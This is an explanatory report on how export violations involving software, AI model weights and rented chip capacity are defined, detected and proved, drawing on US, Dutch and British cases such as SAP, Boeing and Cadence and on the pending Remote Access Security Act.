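# Detecting and Proving Export Violations That Involve Software, Model Weights and Rented Computing Power

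## What counts as a transfer without a shipment, and what must be proved

Export controls are laws that require a government licence before certain goods, software or technical knowledge may go to certain countries, people or uses. In the United States, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) runs the controls on civilian and "dual-use" items, which have both civilian and military uses. BIS enforces the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which are based mainly on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. Since 2022 BIS has also restricted the most powerful chips for training artificial intelligence, which suppliers need a licence to ship to China.

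Most of the export control system developed around physical goods. But software and technical drawings can leave a country over a network in minutes, and so can the weights of an AI model (the numbers set by training, which can be copied as a file). A foreign company can also use a controlled chip without receiving it, by renting time on a machine that stays in Malaysia or Virginia. If the reported figures are right, rented chips could raise China's total access to advanced AI computing by about 60 per cent in 2026, according to *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)*, a brief from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy.

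### The paper trail of a shipped server

Shipping a server out of the United States by air or sea creates records at nearly every step. The exporter files an electronic customs declaration that lists the goods, their value, their control classification, the buyer and the destination. The carrier issues a bill of lading or an air waybill, a receipt for the cargo that names the sender and the consignee. The manufacturer keeps a list of serial numbers, so investigators who find a machine in one country can trace it to a sale in another. BIS's *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations* lists pre-licence checks and post-shipment verifications among the activities carried out abroad. In these, an officer visits the buyer to see whether the goods are there and how they are being used. Smugglers do falsify shipping papers, but the exporter, carrier, manufacturer and government each hold some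 of the records, and a forger has to make them all agree.

Little of this helps when nothing is shipped:

| Record | When someone downloads a file | When someone rents a chip |
|---|---|---|
| Customs declaration | None | Covers only the chip's own trip to the data centre |
| Bill of lading | None | Covers only the same trip |
| Serial number | None, since one copy is identical to the next | Identifies the chip but not its user |
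| End-use visit | An officer can search one computer, but copies may sit elsewhere | The officer finds the chip where it should be |

Downloading a file leaves the original in place, so a stocktake finds nothing missing. Instead of shipping papers, investigators have access logs, which record which account did what, when and from which network address. Usually a single company writes and keeps these logs, often the company under investigation or its supplier, and no customs service holds a copy.

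### Export, release, intangible transfer and remote access

The EAR define an export as an "actual shipment or transmission out of the United States", by any means. A crate of servers flown to Shanghai is an export, and so is an e-mail that sends a controlled chip-making process from an engineer in Texas to a colleague in Shanghai. The e-mail is an intangible transfer, which means sending controlled software or technical information electronically or by speech, without moving anything physical.

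The EAR use "release" to mean actually revealing controlled technology or source code (the human-readable form of a program) to a foreign person, which can happen without anything crossing a border. If an engineer in California shows a visiting foreign researcher controlled source code on a screen, the EAR treat this as a "deemed export" to the researcher's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency. Revealing object code, the compiled form that a machine runs and a person cannot readily read, is not a deemed export, but sending it abroad is still an export.

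Remote access is the use of a chip, a program or a model over a network while it stays where it is. A company in Beijing that trains a model on rented chips in Malaysia sends data and instructions to the chips and receives results. The chips do not leave Malaysia and nobody reveals their design, so using them this way is neither an export nor a release.

### What an enforcer has to show

In a civil case under the EAR, BIS must show that an item was controlled, that someone transferred or released it, that the recipient, destination or use required a licence, and that there was no licence.

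The first part is usually simple for a chip, because the maker publishes the specifications, but it is harder for a file. The EAR cover everything in the United States and US-origin items anywhere, but an item needs a licence only where another part of the rules requires one, and software or technology that its owner has published generally falls outside the EAR. Leaks do not fit this rule neatly. In *Revisions to Definitions in the Export Administration Regulations* (2016), BIS agreed with a commenter that the definition of "published" did not address material posted by someone other than its rightful owner, and left such cases to other laws. An investigator therefore has to establish what a file contained and whether it was already public, and a file name in a log is rarely enough to prove either.

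The third part depends on more than the recipient's address. According to the law firm Greenberg Traurig, advanced chips have needed a licence since November 2023 when the buyer's headquarters or ultimate parent is in Macau or in Country Group D:5, the EAR's list of countries under a US arms embargo, which includes China. Below, "D:5 company" means any such buyer. The Singapore subsidiary of a Chinese group is a D:5 company, so a delivery address in Singapore is not a defence.

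Holding a licence is not always enough, because licences carry conditions. A January 2026 rule in the Federal Register on chip shipments to China includes a condition requiring the buyer to run rigorous know-your-customer checks (verifying who a customer is and who owns it) to keep unauthorised parties from using the chips remotely. If such a condition is broken, BIS can build a case on that breach without having to argue that the remote use was itself an export.

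None of the four parts concerns the accused's state of mind, and civil liability mostly does not depend on it. BIS explained in 2016 that someone who uses a password to transfer controlled technology without a licence is liable whether or not that person knew the technology was controlled. Other rules do require knowledge, which under the EAR means actual knowledge or awareness of a high probability that something is so. For example, giving someone else a password violates the EAR only if the person giving it knows that an unlicensed release will result. Criminal liability requires wilfulness, which courts generally take to mean that the defendant knew the conduct was unlawful. The standard of proof also rises from "more likely than not" in a civil case to "beyond reasonable doubt" in a criminal one. The same logs can therefore support a civil penalty against a company but fall well short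 of what is needed to convict any of its employees.

### Actual access and possible access

If a company keeps controlled chip designs in a shared folder that 400 foreign employees have permission to open, but none of them opens it, there has been no release under the EAR. BIS's reasoning is that "theoretical or potential access" does not reveal the technology. Briefly seeing a piece of equipment may not be a release either, because it does not necessarily reveal the technology needed to build it. Some commenters asked BIS to add the word "actually" to the definition, but BIS declined because it considered the meaning already clear.

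The State Department, which controls weapons and military technical data under separate regulations, had long taken the stricter view that theoretical access was enough to count as a release. It dropped that view in the same round of reforms, according to Hughes Hubbard's *Commerce and State Departments Revise Technology Export Definitions*. Under the older policy, a list of permissions could prove a release. Now the list shows only who could have opened the folder, and the investigator needs a log entry, a copy on the employee's laptop or a witness to show who did. A company may therefore be safer from a charge of release if it keeps poor logs, which would give it an incentive not to improve them.

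The principle has limits, though. If someone sends the designs unencrypted to a server in Dublin, the transmission is itself an export to Ireland, and BIS does not have to show that anyone there read them. The rules are stricter for certain encryption software. Merely making it available for download from abroad counts as an export unless the person offering it takes adequate precautions, such as checking the network addresses of the systems that request it.

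BIS also decided that when an outsider breaks into a database, the hacker causes the release and the unwitting victim does not, just as the first seller of a machine does not cause a later buyer's illegal resale. The victim is liable if it conspired with the intruder, or if it put the technology in the database knowing that the intruder would take it. Under the EAR, the liability of a firm whose model weights are stolen therefore depends on what it knew beforehand, and weak security alone does not make it the exporter.

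### Encrypted transfers

Data sent over the internet passes through many machines, which the sender seldom chooses. Soon after BIS began issuing guidance on cloud computing, Burns (2011) observed that any server along the way might have foreign administrators who could read controlled data in transit, and that the data might pass through a foreign country even when sender and receiver were both in the United States. Read literally, the export rules could have covered much ordinary e-mail.

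BIS dealt with this in 2016 by taking properly encrypted transfers out of the definition of export. The BIS text sets these conditions:

- The technology or software is unclassified.
- It stays encrypted all the way from the sender, or the sender's security boundary within one country, to the recipient or the recipient's own in-country boundary, and no third party gets the means to decrypt it.
- The encryption meets a US federal standard, FIPS 140-2 or its successor, or is at least as effective.
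- Nobody intentionally stores the data in a D:5 country. Data merely passing through on the internet does not count as stored.

The definition permits a company to decrypt and re-encrypt inside its own boundary, for example to scan for viruses. It does not cover a service that encrypts the connection but gives an outside provider the key, because the provider is then a third party who can read the contents.

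Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs* (2026) gives the example of a company that backs up its e-mail to a foreign server. Complete copies of controlled documents may then be stored abroad without an export having taken place. An export occurs when the company gives somebody abroad the means to read them. The exclusion does not remove the licence requirement for the final reader, since a recipient who decrypts controlled technology causes a release and needs authorisation for it.

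A network record of a very large transfer to a foreign address may be most of the case if the controlled data was unencrypted, but it does not prove a violation by itself if the data meets the conditions. In that case, the investigator has to find out who held the key and when they used it. That usually requires records from a different system, and perhaps from a different company.

### Why BIS treated cloud computing as a service

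The treatment of rented computing goes back to a letter answering a company that wanted to sell computing capacity over the internet. BIS (2009) replied that supplying capacity is a service outside the EAR, because the provider does not ship or transmit any commodity, software or technology to the user. The provider is not the exporter if a foreign customer then exports data produced on the machines, and it does not have to ask about a customer's nationality. However, software or non-public manuals that the provider sends to the customer can be exports, and a US provider needs a licence if it knows that its service will directly assist certain missile, chemical or biological weapons work.

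One of the five answers concerned computers exported under a licence exception that barred nationals of Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Sudan and Syria from using them, even remotely. The company said its software sent each job to whatever machines were free, so it could not tell who had used which computer. BIS accepted that the bar did not apply where nobody could distinguish access to individual systems. That reasoning made sense for the shared clouds of 2009 but fits large AI training runs less well, because a provider usually reserves a known block of chips for one customer for weeks or months.

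BIS extended this reasoning in two further opinions. In January 2011 it concluded that a provider needs no deemed export licences for its foreign IT staff, since the provider is not the exporter of what customers store. The law firm Nixon Peabody (2011) noted that the opinions put the burden of compliance on cloud users instead of providers. BIS's *Advisory Opinion on Cloud-based Storefronts* (2014) then considered foreign customers who run a program on a US server without downloading it. It found no export of software, though it allowed that technology might still be exported in the process. Export Law Blog's *Some Clouds Do Have Silver Linings (or Not)* soon objected, using the example of Adobe Photoshop, that the foreign user works with the program exactly as if it were on a local hard drive. The objection is fair if export controls are meant to deny a capability, but BIS had read the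 statute as a control on movement, and its answer is hard to fault on that reading.

Latham & Watkins caution that the three opinions are specific to their facts and deal with providers, not users. BIS has since narrowed their practical effect. According to the law firm Baker McKenzie, BIS warned in 2025 that giving access to advanced chips for training AI models could require a licence if the work might serve military intelligence or weapons of mass destruction in D:5 countries or Macau. The remote access rule, in force since 19 November 2026, also requires a licence to supply chips to a data centre when a party knows that the centre will sell large amounts of computing power to D:5 companies. In *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), the law firm Wiley judges that the rule materially narrows the old position but does not entirely overturn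 it. The licence requirement still applies to the movement of the chips.

### The Remote Access Security Act

Congress has been considering a more direct route, the Remote Access Security Act, which would add remote access to the activities covered by the Export Control Reform Act. That law already covers exports, reexports (shipments from one foreign country to another) and transfers within a foreign country. A first version of the bill passed the House of Representatives in September 2024 but stalled in the Senate. The House passed the current version, H.R. 2683, on 12 January 2026 by 369 votes to 22. The bill imposes no controls by itself, so BIS would have to specify in regulations which items, customers and uses need a licence.

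The Congressional Record's *Remote Access Security Act* (2026) defines remote access as a foreign person's access to an item over a network from a different location, if the Secretary of Commerce determines that use of the item could pose a serious risk to national security or foreign policy. The access must also occur "on a purposeful, knowing, reckless, or negligent basis". Freshfields' *Remote Access or Remote Possibility* (2026) reads this as requiring at least negligence about whether remote access is taking place. If so, BIS would have to prove a degree of fault that it need not prove for an ordinary export. The threshold for crimes would not change. The bill would also extend the existing ban on false statements made to obtain an export to those made to obtain remote access. That could be useful, since a lie about who owns a customer is often easier to document than what the customer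 computed.

The proper reach of the law is still in dispute. Representative Michael Baumgartner told the House that the bill concerned users from Russia, Iran, North Korea and China, including Hong Kong and Macau, but the House text has no such limit and applies to any foreign person. The Senate companion, S. 3519, does have one. It also covers only items on the Commerce Control List, the EAR's list of specifically controlled items, and only "infrastructure as a service", the rental of basic computing capacity on which customers install their own software. IAPS considers that service definition too narrow, because a customer could avoid it by training the same model on a managed platform, where the provider runs more of the software. It also warns that a very broad law would give the executive branch sweeping power over ordinary software services.

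The House text appears to cover finished software used over the internet, and therefore AI models. Existing law is unclear on this. When the Commerce Department told Anthropic by letter in June 2026 that it needed a licence to export two of its models, IAPS could not tell whether the requirement applied to customers who used the models online without receiving the weights.

As of 30 July 2026, the Senate had not voted on the companion bill, and Freshfields named the annual defence bill for fiscal year 2027 as one way that bill might become law. *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) reports that the defence bill had passed the full House and the Senate Armed Services Committee by mid-October. The two chambers' versions still had to be reconciled.

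## How past violations came to light and what followed

In cases about software and technical data, the lead for an investigation has usually come from the company or institution that lost or sent the files. Governments have brought these cases under the EAR, under the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR), which are the State Department's rules for military items, and under sanctions laws, which bar many dealings with particular countries, companies and people, whatever the item. One e-mail can break several of these laws at once, so counting only EAR cases would miss much of the evidence.

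### Ten cases involving software or technical data

The ten cases below are prominent ones, not a random sample. The years run from the first known breach to the settlement or sentence. The Cadence, RTX and Bosch cases also involved physical goods.

| Case | Channel | How it came to light | Decisive evidence | Years | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| John Reece Roth | Students' access to data; files carried and e-mailed to China | University's export control officer raised concerns | Her warnings to him | 2005–2009 | 4 years in prison |
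| SAP | Downloads and cloud use from Iran | Company's disclosure | Users' network addresses | 2010–2021 | Over $8 million |
| 3D Systems | Drawings e-mailed to China | BIS subpoena, then company's disclosures | The e-mails and drawings | 2012–2023 | About $27 million |
| Microsoft | Software licences and cloud services | Company's disclosure | Sales and activation records | 2012–2023 | About $3.3 million |
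| Boeing | Downloads by staff in China and elsewhere | Company's disclosure | Download records | 2013–2024 | $51 million |
| Cadence | Downloads from company portals | Not public; no voluntary disclosure | Staff e-mails about the customer's identity | 2015–2025 | Over $140 million |
| RTX | Technical data sent to foreign staff and suppliers; laptops taken abroad | Company's disclosures | Company's own reviews | 2017–2024 | $200 million |
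| Yuksel Senbol | Military drawings shared with Turkey | Not public | Guilty plea | 2019–2024 | 15 months in prison |
| Bosch | Software and sensors for Huawei | Company's disclosure | Company's knowledge of the end user | 2020–2026 | About $36 million |
| Former ASML and NXP engineer | Messaging apps and Google Drive | Employers reported an intrusion | Copied files at his home | 2023–2025 | 3 years in prison |

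The seven company cases took a median of 11 years from first breach to settlement, while the three individuals were sentenced within about five. Evidence can be lost in that time. The EAR generally require exporters to keep records for five years, so a company may lawfully have deleted the access logs from the first breach long before anyone asks for them. In most of these cases the proof came from the company's own systems, and some of the most damaging evidence was in messages between colleagues. For example, a download log could show that a Chinese customer had received Cadence's chip-design software, but e-mails were needed to show that staff knew who the customer really was.

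### Two insiders

Roth was a plasma physicist at the University of Tennessee who worked on a US Air Force project to control the flight of drones. He gave a Chinese and an Iranian graduate student access to the project's data, which counted as exporting it even though both students were in Tennessee. In 2006 he also carried project documents on a lecture tour of China, and had a paper containing controlled data e-mailed to him there through a Chinese professor's account. The university's export control officer had warned him that the work was controlled. A jury convicted him in 2008, and a judge sentenced him to four years in prison the following year. On appeal Roth argued that prosecutors had to prove he knew the data were on the government's list of military items. The appeals court disagreed in 2011, holding that he only had to know his conduct was unlawful, which the officer's warnings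 made hard for him to deny.

The Dutch case followed the same pattern with newer tools. German Aksenov, a Russian engineer, had worked for ASML, which makes chip-making machines, and for the chip maker NXP. Between January 2023 and August 2024 he sent files about setting up chip production lines to contacts in Russia through Signal, Telegram and Google Drive, according to WorldECR's *Netherlands sentences engineer in landmark sanctions case* (2025). The authorities learned of the breach only because the two companies noticed unauthorised access to their systems and reported it. Investigators then found copied files at his home, according to Vifflin's Reuters report, *Former ASML employee gets jail sentence for leaking tech files* (2025). Aksenov said he had kept the documents to maintain his professional knowledge.

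In July 2025 the Rotterdam court convicted him of computer intrusion and of giving Russia technical assistance in breach of EU sanctions. It could not establish exactly when he took the files, and it found too little evidence that anyone had paid him. It sentenced him to three years, one less than prosecutors wanted. Vifflin dates his arrest to August 2023, but this conflicts with a finding that he was still sharing files a year later, so August 2024 seems more likely.

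The Dutch domestic intelligence service also contributed to the case, though apparently not at the start. The Dutch IT magazine Computable reported that the service had sent prosecutors a notice, dated 23 December, about his contact with an officer of the SVR, Russia's foreign intelligence service. Prosecutors also believed he had delivered USB sticks in Moscow. If he did, the most sensitive part of the transfer may have left no network record.

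### Three companies

3D Systems, a South Carolina maker of 3D printers, owned a business called Quickparts that made parts to customers' designs. Quickparts e-mailed customers' drawings, including controlled aerospace and military designs, to China to get price quotes. BIS subpoenaed the company in 2017. While collecting records to respond, 3D Systems found further possible violations, which it disclosed from 2018 onwards. In February 2023 it agreed to pay $20 million to the State Department, about $2.8 million to BIS and up to $4.5 million to the Justice Department, which had accused it of making false claims under government contracts.

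Different legal maximums probably account for part of the gap between the first two sums. In *Strengthening Export Control Enforcement*, Peters (2026), the head of export enforcement at BIS, told Congress that the maximum civil penalty under the EAR is twice the value of the transaction or about $374,000, whichever is higher. Under the ITAR it is about $1.2 million for each violation. A drawing attached to a request for a quote has no sale price, so the effective limit under the EAR is $374,000.

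Microsoft sold software licences and related services, including cloud services, to customers in Cuba, Iran, Syria, Russia and Crimea. The US Treasury counted 1,339 apparent violations from 2012 to 2019, involving about $12 million in sales. Microsoft often sold through resellers and did not always know who the final customer was, and its screening missed some names written in Cyrillic. After the screening blocked a subsidiary of one sanctioned Russian company, Microsoft staff in Russia placed the orders under a pseudonym. Microsoft voluntarily disclosed the apparent violations and in April 2023 agreed to pay nearly $3 million to the Treasury and about $350,000 to BIS. Activation records could show where the software was running, but the reseller arrangements made it hard to tell who was using it, and investigators of rented computing power face a similar problem.

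RTX, the defence company formerly called Raytheon Technologies, settled the largest of the ten cases in August 2024. The State Department alleged 750 ITAR violations. In some, RTX had wrongly classified military items and then sent them or their technical data abroad without a licence, including to China. In others, employees took laptops holding controlled data to countries such as Iran, Lebanon and Russia. RTX disclosed all the violations, many of which came from Rockwell Collins, which it had bought in 2018. Evidently, a buyer that reviews an acquired company's files can find breaches that the previous owner had missed for years. The State Department set the penalty at $200 million and let RTX spend half of it on improving compliance.

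### Routes of discovery

The government learned of five of the ten cases through voluntary disclosures by SAP, Microsoft, Boeing, RTX and Bosch. Employers reported the Dutch engineer, a university compliance officer raised concerns about Roth, and 3D Systems made its disclosures after a BIS subpoena. There is no public account of what first alerted the government to Cadence or Senbol. None of the ten cases is known to have started with the press, an intelligence report or a government audit.

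The government may learn of a violation through "voluntary disclosure" long after the company does. SAP, for instance, had received audit warnings and whistleblower complaints years before it went to the authorities. Morrison Foerster's *DOJ National Security Division Issues First “Near-Miss” Non-Prosecution Agreement* (2026) describes the clearest example, a case about networking equipment and services. Between 2018 and 2022, the Russian subsidiary of Extreme Networks filled 11 orders for a Russian missile manufacturer, and some of its staff hid the customer's identity from the compliance department. A whistleblower complained in April 2022, and the company investigated. It reopened the inquiry several months later after receiving more allegations. In October a journalist contacted the company with further evidence, and the company went to the Justice Department days before the article appeared.

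Prosecutors decided that this was too late to count as voluntary disclosure but gave the company credit for its earlier inquiries. Extreme Networks agreed in October 2026 to pay about $976,000 to the Justice Department and $1.5 million to the Treasury. The route of discovery in this case could reasonably be classed as whistleblower, press or disclosure. Some of the five voluntary disclosures above may have started in similar ways that were never made public.

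### Why the known cases are a skewed sample

A violation enters the public record only if somebody notices it, somebody tells the government, and the government brings a case. Some kinds of violation are much more likely than others to pass all three steps. Nobody knows the real numbers, but as an invented example, suppose companies accidentally send controlled files abroad 100 times and disclose 30 of these breaches, while insiders steal files 100 times and their employers notice and report two. If every report led to a case, the record would contain 15 accidents for every theft, although the two were equally common.

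Known cases probably overrepresent large Western companies with compliance departments, which have the logs and staff to find a breach and a reason to report it. The Justice Department declined to prosecute Bosch, citing its disclosure among other reasons, according to Miller & Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls 2025 Year-in-Review and 2026 Mid-Year Update* (2026). A shell company that exists to rent chips for a hidden customer has no such incentive. Yvo Amar, a Dutch lawyer whom WorldECR interviewed about the engineer's case, said that such cases are rare because authorities find the violations extremely difficult to trace, but that employers were reporting them more often. If so, prosecutions could rise because of more reporting, even if theft has not increased.

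Governments also look mainly for goods. Morrison Foerster's *Managing Export Control Risks in the AI Chip Ecosystem* (2026) explains that export investigations can start with end-use checks, cargo detentions at ports or whistleblowers. In fiscal year 2025 (October 2024 to September 2025), the Bureau of Industry and Security completed 1,840 end-use checks, detained 705 shipments and seized 232, according to its *Annual Report to Congress*. One company in a recent chip-smuggling case failed an end-use check in Singapore. But cargo inspections do not detect downloads. Even for goods, Peters told Congress that the volume and complexity of violations "plainly outpace our current resources".

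Some transfers are prosecuted under other laws and do not appear in export-enforcement statistics. Evertiq's *Former SK hynix employee jailed for leaking information to Chinese firm* (2026) describes a man who worked at the Korean chip maker's office in China and printed or photographed documents from the company's server. He was jailed for leaking the trade secrets they contained. US prosecutors charged Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, with trade-secret theft and economic espionage. BIS describes Liming Li's offence as theft of trade secrets and export of technology to China, but in May 2025 he was sentenced to a year and a day in prison on a trade-secrets charge. Prosecutors may prefer such charges because these do not require proof that a file needed an export licence.

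The table therefore cannot show how often software or technical data leaves a country illegally, or which channel is most common. It is better evidence of what a successful case needs. In nearly all ten cases, someone inside an organisation had access to the records and a reason to hand them over.

### Penalty totals

BIS says it imposed about $324 million in penalties in calendar year 2025, up from about $16 million in 2024. The 2025 figure consists of $108 million in civil penalties and $216 million in criminal fines, forfeitures and restitution. About two-thirds of it appears to come from one case. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Cadence Design Systems Agrees To Plead Guilty And Pay Over $140 Million*, Cadence agreed to pay nearly $118 million in criminal penalties and more than $95 million in civil penalties, for a total of about $213 million, or 66 per cent of the BIS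 figure. However, each agency gave Cadence credit for part of what it paid the other, so the company's net payment was a little over $140 million, which would be 43 per cent.

Cadence probably accounts for 88 per cent of the civil penalties for export violations that the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) imposed in fiscal 2025. This share counts Cadence's $95.3 million penalty in full, although the settlement suspended half of it until Cadence paid its criminal penalty. BIS seems to count penalties before credits, because the ten civil fines it lists for the year add up to its stated total of $108,070,105 only if Cadence's full penalty is included. Cadence also accounts for 93 per cent of the criminal fines in the same fiscal year.

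Much of the remainder comes from a fraud case involving helicopter parts and the Philippines, in which the defendants owed about $75 million in fines and forfeitures. Without these two cases, the 2025 total would be roughly $35 million, about double the 2024 total. Indictments rose by 45 per cent, from 112 to 162. Enforcement increased, but by much less than one would conclude from the headline figures. A single large case can also make software look like a priority when the agency has brought very few software cases.

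### The hardware cases of 2026

Only one of those ten civil cases, Cadence, involved software or technology. The other nine involved goods such as silicon wafers, solder, machine parts and an aircraft. BIS also counted 65 people and companies with criminal convictions, and its case descriptions mention software, technology or technical data for only four: Cadence, Senbol, Li and Richard Shih. Firearms and aircraft parts appear far more often. Shih sent software to China along with analytical equipment.

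The civil settlements of early 2026 were also about goods. Most involved SMIC, China's leading chip manufacturer, which is on BIS's Entity List of foreign parties that suppliers generally need a licence to serve. Kharon (2026) counts four settlements between January and April:

- Exyte, a German company, paid $1.5 million.
- Applied Materials, a maker of chip-making equipment, paid $252 million.
- Solventum, a health-care company, paid more than $1.5 million.
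- Coastal PVA, which sells brushes used in chip manufacturing, also paid more than $1.5 million.

The four hardware cases total more than $256 million, nearly all of it from Applied Materials. Bosch's $36 million settlement in June is the only one of that year's BIS cases described here that involved software, and it also covered sensors. The hardware total is about seven times as large, but that is weak evidence of how seriously BIS takes software, because without Applied Materials the hardware total would be smaller than Bosch's settlement.

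Companies also disclose violations that don't involve software. Arnold & Porter (2026) note that BIS fined Exyte even though it had disclosed its violations and cooperated, and unaffiliated distributors had made the transfers. With hardware, unlike software, investigators also have other ways to find violations. In March 2026 prosecutors charged three people, including a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro, with conspiring to send $2.5 billion worth of servers to China through companies in Southeast Asia. The charges are unproven, but moving servers on that scale leaves records that the defendants do not fully control.

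### Britain and the European Union

British export controls cover electronic transfers of controlled software and technology as well as shipments, and HM Revenue and Customs investigates breaches. It often accepts a "compound settlement", a payment that lets the exporter avoid prosecution, and usually publishes the amount without the exporter's name. No published British figures appear to separate electronic transfers from shipments, for either settlements or prosecutions, so outsiders cannot tell whether Britain has punished many illegal electronic transfers or hardly any.

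EU member states enforce export controls and sanctions through their own authorities and courts, and there appears to be no EU-wide total for electronic transfers either. The best-documented example is from the Netherlands. Amar told WorldECR that the engineer's conviction was, to his knowledge, the first Dutch case about digital exports or technical assistance. Prosecutors could have used export control law but chose sanctions law, so a search limited to export-control convictions would miss the case. Amar thought they probably made that choice for technical reasons.

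*Sanctions 2026* (Bennink, Webb and colleagues, 2026) describes other Dutch cases, most of which involve goods or construction work. In May 2025 an appeal court in The Hague sentenced a company manager to 18 months for a scheme to send dual-use electronics to Russia, mainly through the Maldives. The engineer received twice as long, but he had also broken into his employers' computers, so the comparison does not prove that Dutch courts treat data more severely than goods. Dutch prosecutors may reduce a company's fine by up to half if it promptly reports an offence and cooperates fully. Like the American policies, this rewards companies for reporting offences, which adds to the bias in the record.

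### Penalties for renting out computing power

As of early December 2026, no government is known to have penalized a company under export controls solely for renting out computing power. BIS's list for fiscal 2025 contains no such case. The AI chip prosecutions that Morrison Foerster describes all concern shipments. Microsoft's penalty did cover cloud services, but it rested mainly on sanctions law and also covered software sales.

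The nearest case is Dutch and, so far as is known, has not led to a penalty. In May 2026 the Dutch fiscal investigation service arrested two people in an inquiry linked to Stark Industries, a web-hosting company that the EU had sanctioned a year earlier. Bennink and colleagues report that much of Stark's equipment had moved to a new Dutch company, WorkTitans, which investigators regard as a cover for Stark. A second Dutch company supplied the internet connection. The suspected offence is indirectly making economic resources available to a sanctioned party. Prosecutors can prove this offence without showing that anything was exported, but they must show that a customer or owner is under sanctions, and most Chinese AI companies are not subject to EU asset freezes.

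The lack of penalties does not show that cloud providers have complied. BIS had long treated rented computing as a service outside the EAR, so in many cases there was no violation to punish, and its remote access rule is only weeks old. If cases under that rule take as long as the company cases in the table, the first penalties may not come until the 2030s.

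## Proving that a file was downloaded or sent

Access logs were central to two large American settlements, one with the German software company SAP in 2021 and the other with Boeing in 2024. The settlements meant that no court tested the logs, but the published documents describe them in some detail.

### SAP's downloads from Iran

SAP's customers downloaded programs, upgrades and patches from online portals. The files came either from SAP's own servers or from an American content delivery network, a company that stores copies of files on servers in many places and sends them out for the owner. In its agreement with the U.S. Department of Justice (2021), SAP admitted that users in Iran had received 25,354 downloads between 2010 and 2017, including 19,567 from SAP's servers and 5,787 from the delivery network.

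Most of the downloads, 24,634, went to 14 Iranian-controlled shell companies registered outside Iran. The other 720 went to 31 customers, mainly multinationals with lawful operations elsewhere. The delivery company handled all 720, so an investigator who looked only at SAP's servers would have missed all 31 customers.

The multinationals and the shell companies probably required different proof. A multinational could lawfully download a patch in Frankfurt but not in Tehran, so the case depended on the network address of each download. For the shell companies, the account was strong evidence because they had bought the software for use only in Iran. The charging letter published with the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Order Relating to SAP SE* lists each shell company's downloads alongside its licences, maintenance contracts and payments.

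That list also shows that the number of downloads is a poor guide to the size of a deal. One shell company paid about $35,000 and made 5,783 downloads, more than any other, while another paid about $2.3 million and made 848. Two others are listed as paying exactly the same amount, to the cent. They may have bought the same package, or somebody may have copied an entry by mistake, so contract records need checking as much as logs do.

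According to OFAC (2021), the US Treasury's sanctions office, SAP's internal investigation used IP address data to confirm that users in Iran were downloading its software. An internal audit had warned in 2006 that SAP was not identifying the countries where its software was being downloaded, but the company did not start blocking IP addresses in embargoed countries until July 2015. It went to the authorities in September 2017. OFAC concluded that SAP had reason to know about the Iranian downloads from its own IP address data.

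A check of addresses alone would have missed some of the shell companies, which got around the blocking by making their downloads appear to come from a permitted country. Investigators also could not tell from the logs which managers knew about the Iranian customers. For that, they had internal messages, interviews, and the websites of resellers that advertised their Iranian business. There was less evidence about SAP's cloud services. About 2,360 users in Iran had access to them, but the settlement documents do not describe what these users did there.

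OFAC counted 190 apparent violations by SAP, one for each sale of a licence, maintenance or a cloud subscription, and BIS charged a single continuing violation, so neither agency treated each download as a separate offence. SAP paid BIS $3.29 million and gave up $5.14 million in revenue to the Justice Department, which agreed not to prosecute. Dechert's *U.S. Government Targets Foreign Cloud and Software Service Provider* (2021) puts the combined settlement at $10.6 million, but that figure includes $2.1 million that OFAC treated as covered by the other two payments.

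### Boeing's document library

Boeing keeps technical documents in a digital repository called the Boeing Library System. The U.S. Department of State's *Proposed Charging Letter* alleges that three Chinese employees at Boeing sites in China downloaded controlled military data from it on 25 occasions between 2013 and 2017. The files included data on the F-15, F-18 and F-22 fighters, the Apache helicopter and two air-launched missiles. Employees and contractors in 18 other countries, including Russia, made 80 more downloads between 2013 and 2018. These 105 downloads make up just over half of the 199 violations in the letter.

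The records were less complete for the second group. Boeing could give the number of downloads but not the number of people, which the letter calls "indeterminate". For one document, it also could not determine the location "for technical reasons". The letter does not explain either gap, but shared accounts or missing fields in old logs could have caused them.

Boeing examined the records first and reported its findings in 24 voluntary disclosures between December 2017 and September 2022. Some of these were only summaries, so the State Department had to estimate the number of certain violations. To assess the damage, officials read copies of the files. They concluded that some of the exports to China had harmed national security and that one to Russia could have done so. A list of document numbers and download times would not have been enough to reach those conclusions, so an investigator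 needs to preserve the exact version of each file along with the log.

Clifford Chance's *Sky High Penalty* (2024) reports that Boeing settled without admitting or denying the allegations. The State Department suspended $24 million of the $51 million penalty so that Boeing could spend it on compliance. Boeing also had to hire an outside compliance officer for at least two years and accept at least two external audits, according to an AFP report in Malay Mail (2024).

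### Rebuilding one download

Suppose a distributor in Kuala Lumpur has an account on an American company's download portal, and an investigator suspects that somebody in Iran used it to obtain a program. To prove this, the investigator has to connect several records, usually by matching the account number, session number and time. Time zones are a common source of error. If one system records German time and another records UTC, their timestamps for the same event will differ by one or two hours.

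The account record gives the customer's name, e-mail address, contract and means of payment. It proves that someone opened an account with those details and that the company allowed that account to download certain products. But customers supply most of the details themselves, so they may be false, and a real contract may belong to a shell company, as in the SAP case. The investigator also needs the record as it stood on the day of the download, because later changes to the name or permissions may have overwritten it.

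The sign-in event shows that someone used the account's password, and perhaps a code from a phone, at a particular time, but it does not identify the person. Ten engineers may share one support login, or an intruder may have stolen the password. A phone code narrows the possibilities, though people can share those codes too. Sessions can also stay open for days, so whoever downloaded the file on Thursday may not be the person who signed in on Monday.

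Next comes the network address. A location database assigns blocks of addresses to countries, based largely on registration records and network measurements. It is usually right about the country and much less reliable about the city, and there are several ways for it to be wrong:

- A virtual private network (VPN) sends a user's traffic through another machine, and the log contains that machine's address. A user in Tehran can appear to be in Dubai.
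- A company may route all its foreign offices through one gateway. An employee in Iran could then appear to be in Germany without trying to hide anything.
- Owners sell and reassign blocks of addresses, so today's database may give the wrong country for a download in 2019. The investigator needs the version from that time.
- If a content delivery network sits between the user and the company, the company's own log may contain only the network's address. The user's address is then in the delivery company's records.

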